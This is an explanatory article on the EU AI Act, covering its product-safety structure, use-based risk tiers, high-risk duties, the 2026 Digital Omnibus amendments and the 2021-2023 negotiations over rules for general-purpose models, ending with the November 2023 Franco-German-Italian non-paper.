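# The EU AI Act's use-based risk tiers and its rules for general-purpose AI models

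## What kind of law the AI Act is

The Artificial Intelligence Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), and sets detailed requirements for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, exams, credit decisions and medical devices. Chatbot makers must let people know they are talking to a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that run products such as ChatGPT. The Act adds almost no new duties for most other AI.

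The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds people and companies throughout the EU directly. The EU's other main type of law, the directive, sets a goal that each member state then writes into its own statutes, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about*. The choice of a regulation fits the two reasons for the law given in the legal scholar Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. Legislators wanted to address harms to health, safety and fundamental rights that older laws did not sufficiently cover, and they feared that national governments would each write their own AI rules and so break up the single European market.

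The Act's legal basis comes mostly from that second worry. The EU can legislate only where its founding Treaties give it the power, and the Act relies mainly on its power to remove conflicts between national rules that hinder trade. A member state therefore may not restrict AI systems beyond what the Act allows. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

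### Who writes an EU law

Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each amend it. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the proposal becomes law only if both approve the same text within three rounds, or "readings".

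Much of the bargaining happens in trilogues, informal meetings where representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission look for a compromise. The Treaties do not mention them. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a research briefing for the Parliament, traces the practice to the early 1990s and counts 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024. The rapporteur, the member of the Parliament in charge of the bill, leads the Parliament's team, and the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments. They work from a four-column document that sets out each institution's position and the compromise so far. The Parliament and the Council must still formally approve the result. Members of the Parliament can in principle amend it then, but any amendment sends the bill back to the Council, which gives them a strong reason not to.

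The AI Act took this route. The Commission published its draft in April 2021, negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act was signed in June 2024. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have since amended the Act once, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication and six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply.

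Trilogues make the law harder to interpret later. Del Monte cites a ruling in which an EU court treats them as decisive phases of lawmaking and finds that the lack of detailed, uniform minutes makes them less transparent. Someone who wants to know why a clause took its final form may have little to consult except the recitals.

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give the legislators' reasons. They do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to an unofficial guide, *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. For example, under the AI Act a part is a "safety component" if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Omnibus adds to that article that a part fulfils a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or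 to property. A recital then explains that software which only provides convenience or helps the user has no safety function. A company whose software predicts which floor a passenger wants could cite that recital to argue that its software has no safety function.

Annexes come at the end of a law and contain lists and technical detail. They are as binding as the articles. Two of the AI Act's annexes matter a great deal. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment and border control.

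Passing a new law takes years, so the legislators let the Commission change some parts of the Act on its own through delegated acts, for example by adding a use to Annex III. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power at any time. The Commission cannot add to the list of banned practices this way, so legislators had to use the full legislative procedure, in the Omnibus, to ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

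### The product-safety model

Smuha describes the Act as "a product safety legislation at heart". The EU has regulated physical products for decades, and the Act borrows most of its mechanisms from the EU's common template for product rules, the New Legislative Framework. The Commission explains this template in a handbook called the Blue Guide, which it revised in 2022 (KAN, *Blue Guide updated*).

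The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014) sets out the essential health and safety requirements for lifts in broad terms. For instance, it requires devices that stop the car from falling freely, but manufacturers can work out their own solution and show that it meets the requirement.

It is usually easier to follow a harmonised standard, a detailed technical specification that a European standards body writes to fit the law. For lifts, that body is the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), according to the European Commission's *Lifts*. Once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a lift that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a maker who doesn't follow it must prove that its own design meets those requirements.

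Before selling a product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, checking the product against the requirements, and draws up technical documentation that it must keep for ten years. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body does part of the checking. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark, familiar from goods such as kettles and teddy bears, and can sell the product across the EU. Public authorities mainly act afterwards, through what EU law calls market surveillance, looking for dangerous products on sale and taking them off the market. They do not license each new design of lift beforehand. According to EUR-Lex's summary *Ensuring lift safety*, importers must also check that the makers of safety components did their assessments properly.

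High-risk AI systems go through much the same sequence. The Act sets essential requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The company assesses its system, attaches the CE mark and puts it on sale. For most of the uses in Annex III, the company does the assessment alone; only biometric systems may need a notified body. National authorities monitor the market from then on.

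The AI Act shares two features with other product law. First, duties generally begin when a product reaches the market. A lift company is free to test prototypes in its own shaft, and an AI developer can do research and laboratory testing before release without coming under the Act. Second, products are judged by their intended use. Under Directive 2014/33/EU, the safety requirements for lifts apply only to risks that exist when people use the lift as its maker intended. The AI Act has a similar concept, the "intended purpose", which is the use that the company specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

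Both habits suit lifts well. A lift has one purpose, but a large language model can write code, answer medical questions and sort job applications, and its maker may not have any one use in mind. Standards are also harder to write for AI. EU lift law goes back at least to a directive of 1995, and CEN has a technical committee for lifts, while AI has much less of this to draw on. A test for whether software treats job applicants fairly is harder to write than one for whether a cable holds. The AI standards are late, which is one reason the legislators postponed the high-risk duties.

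### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A company's duties under the Act depend on what it makes or does. Article 3 has 68 definitions in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive copy of the law, but only a few are central, and an invented example can illustrate them.

A developer in California trains a large language model. A software firm in Lyon builds a recruitment tool around it, adding a page for uploading CVs, instructions on what the model should look for, and a screen that ranks the candidates. A supermarket chain in Poland buys the tool and uses it to choose whom to interview.

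The training in California produced an AI model, while the finished tool from Lyon is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence the world around it. The ranking of candidates is such an output. The risk tiers apply to systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk one.

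The Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" but not an "AI model". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in academic, legal and technical documents, where they collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but 43 of models. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By these definitions, the Lyon firm's upload page and ranking screen are plainly parts of the system. If the firm had also retrained the model on old job applications, it would be harder to say what it had changed.

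The boundary between a model and an app built on it can decide who is held responsible for harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case over an app called AlienChat, which had produced obscene material. The court held the app's developers responsible, not the maker of the underlying model, because what the developers had added to the model had led it to produce the material.

A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not customers pay. Here, the Californian developer provides the model and the Lyon firm provides the system. The Act covers the developer even though it is based in California, because the rules apply to any provider that places AI on the EU market. If the Polish chain had hired a contractor to build the tool and then used it under the chain's own name, the chain would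 also be a provider.

The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The supermarket chain is a deployer, but someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is not. The job applicants are neither providers nor deployers, although the high-risk rules exist to protect them.

Placing on the market means making a model or a system available in the EU for the first time, in the course of business. The Lyon firm places its tool on the market when it first offers the tool to customers in the EU. Selling another copy to the Polish chain a year later is only "making available", a wider term that covers the first supply and every later one. If the firm had built the tool only for its own recruiters, it would be "putting into service", which triggers the duties for systems in the same way. The Californian developer places the model on the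 market separately, when it first supplies the model in the EU, though lawyers disagree about how far the term applies when a developer keeps a model to itself.

### When the rules apply

An EU law can enter into force well before people have to obey all of it. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, and the Omnibus has moved some of those dates. Guides written before July 2026 often give the old dates for the high-risk rules, August 2026 and August 2027.

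| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply; the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin |
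| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material applies |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in the regulated products in Annex I |

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose penalties on these providers until 2 August 2026, as Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* when the duties began. A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line, according to a guide on the legal news site Mondaq.

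## Risk tiers set by what a system is used for

The AI Act assigns an AI system to a risk tier based on the intended purpose described in its provider's documents, which includes the specific context and conditions of use. The size or ability of the underlying model does not affect the tier. For example, a small statistical program that ranks job applicants is in a stricter tier than a far more capable one that recommends films.

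Since the provider writes those documents, it has considerable control over its own classification. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use if its marketing and general presentation promote them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses that the provider does not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour. Such misuse usually does not affect a system's tier. It matters mainly once a system is classified as high-risk, because the provider must then plan for it.

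### The four tiers

The European Commission draws the tiers as a pyramid, with unacceptable risk at the top, then high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk.

In the highest risk tier, Article 5 bans nine practices. Two involve manipulating people or exploiting their age, disability or social situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Three concern policing and surveillance: predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The Act also bans social scoring, inferring emotions at work or in schools, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The ninth ban, which applies from December 2026, covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real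 people without their consent.

Most of these bans have conditions or exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition to look for abduction victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes, but only where national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Companies that break a ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

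A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Annex I covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, but the system is high-risk only if the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and health insurance, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists particular uses within each area, so software that marks exams is high-risk, but software that draws up a school's timetable is not.

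Article 50 sets transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though generative systems on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. A system can have both transparency and high-risk duties, as a chatbot that interviews job applicants would. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts only three levels of risk, following legal scholars who argue that "limited risk" is not a separate level.

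All other AI systems are in the bottom tier. A guide in the National Law Review gives spam filters, stock forecasting and product recommendations as examples. Companies need only support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that applies in every tier. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty by removing the requirement for a "sufficient level" of knowledge. The Act also encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

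### Leaving the high-risk list, and adding to it

Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out of the high-risk tier. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common layout;
- it improves something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
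- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's judgement, for instance by flagging a teacher whose marks have suddenly become harsher;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's health, finances or performance at work.

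The provider decides whether its system qualifies, without needing prior approval. It must write down its reasoning before launch, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask.

Article 7 sets the test that the Commission must apply before it adds a use to Annex III by delegated act. The use must be in one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. To judge the risk, the Commission considers, among other things:

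- how widely people use the system and how independently it acts;
- whether it has already caused harm, and how many people it could affect;
- whether those people can opt out, and whether they are in a weak position compared with the deployer;
- whether someone can easily reverse the outcome;
- what benefits the system brings, and whether other EU laws already deal with the risk.

The Commission does not need an absolute measure of risk, because it compares a proposed use with uses already on the list. But it cannot add a new area to the eight that the list covers. A tool that helps its users design viruses would not obviously fit any of them, so the Parliament and the Council would probably have to legislate to classify it as high-risk. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower the overall level of protection.

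### What a high-risk provider must do

Articles 8 to 27 contain the main high-risk duties. Most fall on the provider, and the last few on the other companies involved.

| Articles | Duty |
|---|---|
| 8, 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life: identify them, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the system against measures chosen in advance |
| 10 | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors; look for bias and correct it |
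| 11, 12, 18, 19 | Write technical documentation and keep it for ten years; build in automatic logging and keep the logs |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Design the system so that a person can oversee it, override it and stop it |
| 15 | Make the system accurate, robust and secure against attack |
| 16, 17 | Run a quality management system, carry out the conformity assessment, attach the CE mark and register the system where required |
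| 20, 21 | Correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and cooperate with authorities |
| 22–24 | Providers outside the EU appoint a representative inside it; importers and distributors check that the provider has done its part |
| 25 | A company that turns another firm's system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties |
| 26, 27 | Deployers follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and inform workers; public bodies and some private ones also assess its effect on fundamental rights |

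Many of these duties depend on the system's intended purpose, so a provider cannot do much of this work until it knows what the system is for. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the risks of using the system for that purpose and choose suitable test thresholds. Under Article 10, the training data must represent the people on whom the system is meant to be used and take account of where and in what setting it will be used.

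Providers of Annex III systems mostly assess their own compliance, while AI in an Annex I product goes through the procedure in that product's law, which often involves a check by a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip that check if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can skip it only by also following standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover the AI Act's requirements.

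National market surveillance authorities check systems once they are on sale, but the Omnibus has given some of this work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. If the Lyon firm from the earlier example builds its recruitment tool on the Californian developer's model, national authorities supervise the tool, whereas the AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool sold by the developer itself. A provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

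### One model, four uses

Suppose four companies build on the Californian developer's language model. The Lyon firm makes its CV screener. A phone company puts a customer chatbot on its website. An email service uses the model to filter spam. A start-up sells town councils a tool that reads residents' social media posts over several years, scores how reliable each person seems, and moves low scorers down the waiting list for nursery places.

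| Use | Tier | What the company that builds the system must do | What the model's developer owes under the tier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | High-risk | All the provider duties above, from 2 December 2027 | A written agreement to give the Lyon firm information, technical access and other help |
| Customer chatbot | Transparency duties | Tell customers that they are talking to a machine; mark generated text | Nothing |
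| Spam filter | The rest | Support its staff's understanding of AI | Nothing |
| Social-scoring tool | Banned | Keep it off the market | Nothing |

The CV screener is on the Annex III list, and the Lyon firm is unlikely to qualify for the exemption, because ranking applicants means evaluating them and so counts as profiling. Having a recruiter read the ranking before deciding doesn't make the system any less high-risk, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

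The chatbot would become high-risk, with no change to the model, if the phone company let it judge whether customers were creditworthy enough for a contract. The nursery tool breaks the ban on social scoring because it uses people's behaviour in one setting to treat them worse in an unrelated one. The ban also covers unjustified or disproportionate treatment, even within the same setting, and deciding what is disproportionate takes judgement.

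The developer has very few duties under the tiers in any of the four cases, because the tiers classify systems and it has supplied only a model. Its one duty under them comes from Article 25, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The Act exempts suppliers who publish components under an open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A separate chapter sets out the duties that apply to general-purpose models whatever their use.

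The four companies each chose a use for their systems, but the provider of a general chat assistant offers it for almost anything, which makes it harder to place in a tier. The Act calls this a "general-purpose AI system" and lists no such system in Annex III. If every possible use counted as intended, the provider would have to meet the high-risk duties for hiring, credit, policing and all the other high-risk uses, and it would need data that represented everyone those decisions might affect. If only the uses that the provider names count, the provider mostly has transparency duties, no matter how many people use the assistant to sort job applications.

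A manager at the Polish supermarket chain might paste fifty CVs into such an assistant and ask for the best five. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use can become its provider, so the chain might have to document training data it has never seen and test a model it cannot inspect. The assistant's original provider must help by handing over documentation, explaining known weaknesses and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company that knows most about the assistant could therefore avoid these duties by adding a sentence to its terms, as long as its marketing did not contradict it.

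### Do the tiers measure risk?

The Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but lawmakers sorted uses into tiers in advance. Gasiola and colleagues call this an abstract risk assessment by the legislators and the Commission. They found no specific method for calculating risk in any of the official documents, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. The number of people a system affects is not a criterion in Article 6, so a CV screener for a bakery is in the same tier as one that processes millions of applications.

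In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) contrast the AI Act, which requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without giving a number, with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that an authority set an acceptable failure rate, and that statistical tests then estimate whether a system stays below it. They try this on an automatic braking system, where it is fairly clear what counts as a failure, but it would be much less clear for a CV screener. Their tests measure how often small random changes to an input lead to a wrong answer, so a screener that always marks older applicants down could pass easily.

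Harm to fundamental rights is harder to measure because there is no agreed unit for lost dignity or an unfair trial. Gasiola and colleagues think numbers can still help, but they read the tiers as the result of two balancing exercises. Lawmakers first weigh the possible harm against the system's purpose, then weigh the benefit of regulating it against the burden on companies and public bodies. This would explain why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The software may be just as intrusive in both cases, but lawmakers consider medical and safety purposes worth the intrusion.

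Fixed lists do have the advantage of legal certainty. The Lyon firm can read Annex III and learn that recruitment tools are high-risk before it writes any code. If the tier depended on a calculation, the provider would probably do it and would have an incentive to get a low answer. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and warn that it could put systems in too low a tier. Their warning seems to me a fairly good argument for keeping the lists.

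The Act departs from fixed, use-based categories mainly in the Article 6(3) exemption, which lets providers judge the risk of their own systems. Critics have singled out this provision. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Wachter, who traces its broad exceptions to industry lobbying, and Ebers, who objects that the categories are inflexible and that providers largely certify themselves.

The lists also give less certainty in borderline cases. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that summer. Legal 500 describes classification as the central issue for most businesses.

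### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, which Euronews (2025) reported would give companies more time with tools that analyse CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications. The Omnibus postponed the duties by 16 months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in Annex I products, to 2 August 2028.

Besides the late standards, the recitals published by the European Union cite delays in setting up the national supervisory authorities. Going ahead as planned would have raised the cost of compliance without good reason. The postponement was also part of a wider campaign to cut regulation, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) links the Omnibus to the Commission's aim of making the EU more competitive.

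The Commission had proposed that the duties apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Parliament and the Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies can now plan around a known deadline, but they will have to meet it even if the standards are late again, unless legislators amend the Act a second time.

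A system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this applies to each type and model, so if the Lyon firm sells one copy of its screener before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards. That gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption may not last long for software built on a language model, since providers often replace the model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

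The Omnibus also largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

The legislators made the Act stricter in one area by banning AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. They added the ban in response to the spread of "nudification" apps, which make clothed people appear naked. For intimate images, the ban covers only realistic material that shows identifiable people. It excludes cartoons and edits that expose no more of a person than the original did, such as adding a caption. These limits do not apply to child sexual abuse material.

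Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the ban applies to a provider whose system is meant to make such material. It also applies, whatever the system's intended purpose, if anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of the system without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Those steps could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

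A company that offers the public a general image generator therefore has to consider what people can make with it, regardless of its instructions for use. However, the ban applies to systems, so it does not cover a developer that supplies only the model to other companies.

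## How rules for general-purpose models entered the bill, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act that the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 did not cover developers that supplied only a model. The law firm Taylor Wessing attributes this to low public awareness of general-purpose AI at the time. The Commission's earlier white paper on AI did not mention general-purpose AI either, according to *AI Act and Open Source*, a record of the bill's progress by Open Future, a policy group that supports open-source AI. General-purpose models already existed when the Act was proposed. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, through an interface that accepted almost any task in English.

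Because the risk tiers depend on a system's purpose, legislators could either exempt the developers of general-purpose models or hold them responsible for uses they had not chosen. They tried both approaches before settling on a separate set of rules for the models themselves.

### The Council's drafts, 2021 and 2022

Slovenia, which held the Council's presidency in late 2021, made the first attempt to address general-purpose AI in the bill. Its draft of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), followed written comments from 18 governments and added an Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". The term covered anything that performs broadly useful functions, such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating, and did not yet distinguish a model from a system built on it. According to a recital quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal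 to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a general-purpose system has no intended purpose in the Act's sense, so offering one should not trigger any of the Act's duties.

The duties applied instead to anyone who used such a system for a regulated purpose or built it into a product intended for one. In the earlier example, the Californian developer would have had no duties, and the Lyon firm would have had to meet every high-risk requirement for its CV screener by itself.

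The legal scholar Lilian Edwards criticised this in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which Open Future quotes. She argued that a firm like the one in Lyon almost certainly cannot see the training data or make its supplier change the model, and is unlikely to win such rights by contract. The draft freed large suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft of responsibility, though they had the data, infrastructure and money to test and modify their models.

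France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), deleted Article 52a. It required the provider of any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as part of one, to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy and security. This applied even if the provider released only a pre-trained model and left customers to train it further on their own data. The draft left out automatic logging and human oversight, presumably because these depend more on the finished product. The provider would also assess its own compliance, monitor the system after release and help customers who built high-risk products with it.

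The French drafters dealt with the missing purpose by requiring providers to read any mention of the intended purpose in the high-risk rules as the system's possible use as a high-risk system. Taken literally, this clause would have made the Californian developer manage its model's risks in hiring, exams, credit and border control.

Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, and so was any provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of statistically significant misuse also had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse. The final Act's opt-out for providers whose customers repurpose a system has no explicit good-faith test.

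The French draft started a dispute that lasted through the rest of 2022. Ten industry associations, including the software trade group BSA, responded with *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*. They wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act and, according to Open Future, called its inclusion a "fundamental departure" from the Act's original objective. They also warned that open-source developers would have to comply at every stage of their work, whether or not they put anything on the market. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, made a similar point about open source. He and Andrea Renda later proposed a voluntary code of conduct for model providers, an idea that returned in November 2023.

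The US government also objected, arguing in comments on a later draft that full risk-management duties would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible for general-purpose providers, because they may not see how or where customers use their systems. Edwards had raised the opposite problem with the Slovenian text, that the company choosing the use doesn't know the model. Neither the provider nor its customer can do all the work that the high-risk rules require.

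Ten civil-society organisations concluded that the two should share the duties according to their control and resources. In an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, they argued that only a handful of wealthy companies made general-purpose systems, and that a fault in one system could pass into several hundred applications. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had also argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default because software spreads into new areas much faster than the EU can legislate.

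The Czech presidency, which followed France's, kept general-purpose systems in the bill but postponed deciding how the high-risk requirements would apply to them. Under its September 2022 text, the Commission would first assess the impact and then specify this in implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts with closer involvement from member states than it does for delegated acts. Taylor Wessing reads the Czech version as stricter than the French one because it extended all the high-risk obligations to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways. However, no one could have known how demanding those obligations would be until the Commission had adapted them.

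The Council adopted its provisions on general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022 as part of its general approach, its common negotiating position. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, but the provisions had not changed since September, so ChatGPT could not have shaped them.

### The Parliament's Article 28b

The Parliament took up the subject later. The first draft report by its two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had no amendments on general-purpose AI. The legal affairs committee then proposed a limited set of duties for the original providers of such systems, with an exemption for open-source systems until someone commercialised them.

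ChatGPT made the regulation of general-purpose AI, previously a marginal question, one of the main ones. In 2023 more than 50 experts and institutions signed a brief published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. They argued that the Act should regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle, since rules for applications alone would let developers profit from distant uses of their models without being responsible for them. Some harms, such as privacy violations in collecting training data, happen before anyone builds an application.

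On 14 June 2023 the Parliament voted for a text with a new Article 28b on "foundation models", defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The article applied to every such model, whatever its eventual use.

Stanford CRFM, a university research centre on foundation models, reused much of the Parliament's text in its own proposal and noted what it had borrowed. The Parliament's text would have required providers to register their models in a public EU database and disclose each model's size, the computing power used to train it, its capabilities and limits, its foreseeable risks and its test results. It also included duties on data governance, energy use and safeguards against unlawful output. It exempted some open-source components, but not open-source foundation models.

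The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency wrote for the governments' ambassadors on 28 November, describes how the Council's and the Parliament's positions differed. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk products, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements. The Parliament wanted to regulate the models before anyone built them into a system, and to write the requirements into the law. The note concludes that both wanted to share responsibility more fairly along the chain of companies.

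The two texts would still have treated the Californian developer differently. The Council's version would have covered it because a customer might put its model to a high-risk use such as hiring, so its duties would have depended indirectly on the risk tiers. The Parliament's version would have imposed duties on it for making the model, even if every customer used the model only to filter spam.

### Two tiers for models

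Negotiations between the institutions began on the day of the Parliament's vote, but the first two trilogues settled little on foundation models. At the third, on 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally suggested a two-tier compromise. According to a press account that Open Future quotes, all foundation models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and those with significant impact would also face requirements such as outside audits.

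Two weeks later, the Spanish presidency turned this into a plan in an earlier Council of the EU note, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The plan's stricter tier covered "very capable" foundation models, whose abilities go beyond the current state of the art and which even their makers may not fully understand. Before release, outside experts vetted by a new AI Office would regularly red-team these models, meaning attack them to find weaknesses, and the provider would set up a system for assessing and reducing risks. After release, independent auditors would carry out regular checks.

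There was no reliable way to predict or measure a model's capabilities, so the presidency proposed using the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The Act would presume that a model was very capable if its training took more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The presidency's note did not yet give a figure, but the threshold was meant to catch the strongest models expected in 2024 and 2025. A provider could argue that its model did not belong in the tier, and the AI Office could, in exceptional cases, add a model below the threshold.

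Under the plan, providers of general-purpose systems with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, both provisional thresholds, would also have to arrange outside red-teaming and manage risks, however capable the underlying model. All providers of general-purpose systems would have to say whether customers could use them for high-risk purposes. Providers that allowed such uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each one, and those that forbade them would have to detect and prevent them. As a last resort, the AI Office could suspend a model.

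After the fourth trilogue, on 24 October, a deal on these lines seemed close. According to Taylor Wessing, the Parliament had given up its original plan for uniform rules on every foundation model. On 5 November the presidency presented draft articles, and the main dispute was over who should define the top tier. The Council wanted the Commission to define it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament thought the decision was too important to leave out of the law.

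### The break and the non-paper

The talks broke down a few days later at a technical meeting. Taylor Wessing dates it to 9 November, while *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) gives 10 November, the day the press reported the breakdown. Representatives of several governments, most prominently France, Germany and Italy, now opposed the tiered approach. The Parliament's team reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss. Mangin reported in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that France, Germany and others wanted the rules to depend on the risk posed by AI systems, not by the underlying models.

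France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative around the weekend of 18 and 19 November in a non-paper, an informal document that is not an official government position. It centred on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, the codes would follow principles that the G7 countries had agreed that autumn. Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would oversee AI governance and draw up guidelines, and legislators would concentrate on general-purpose systems and their uses.

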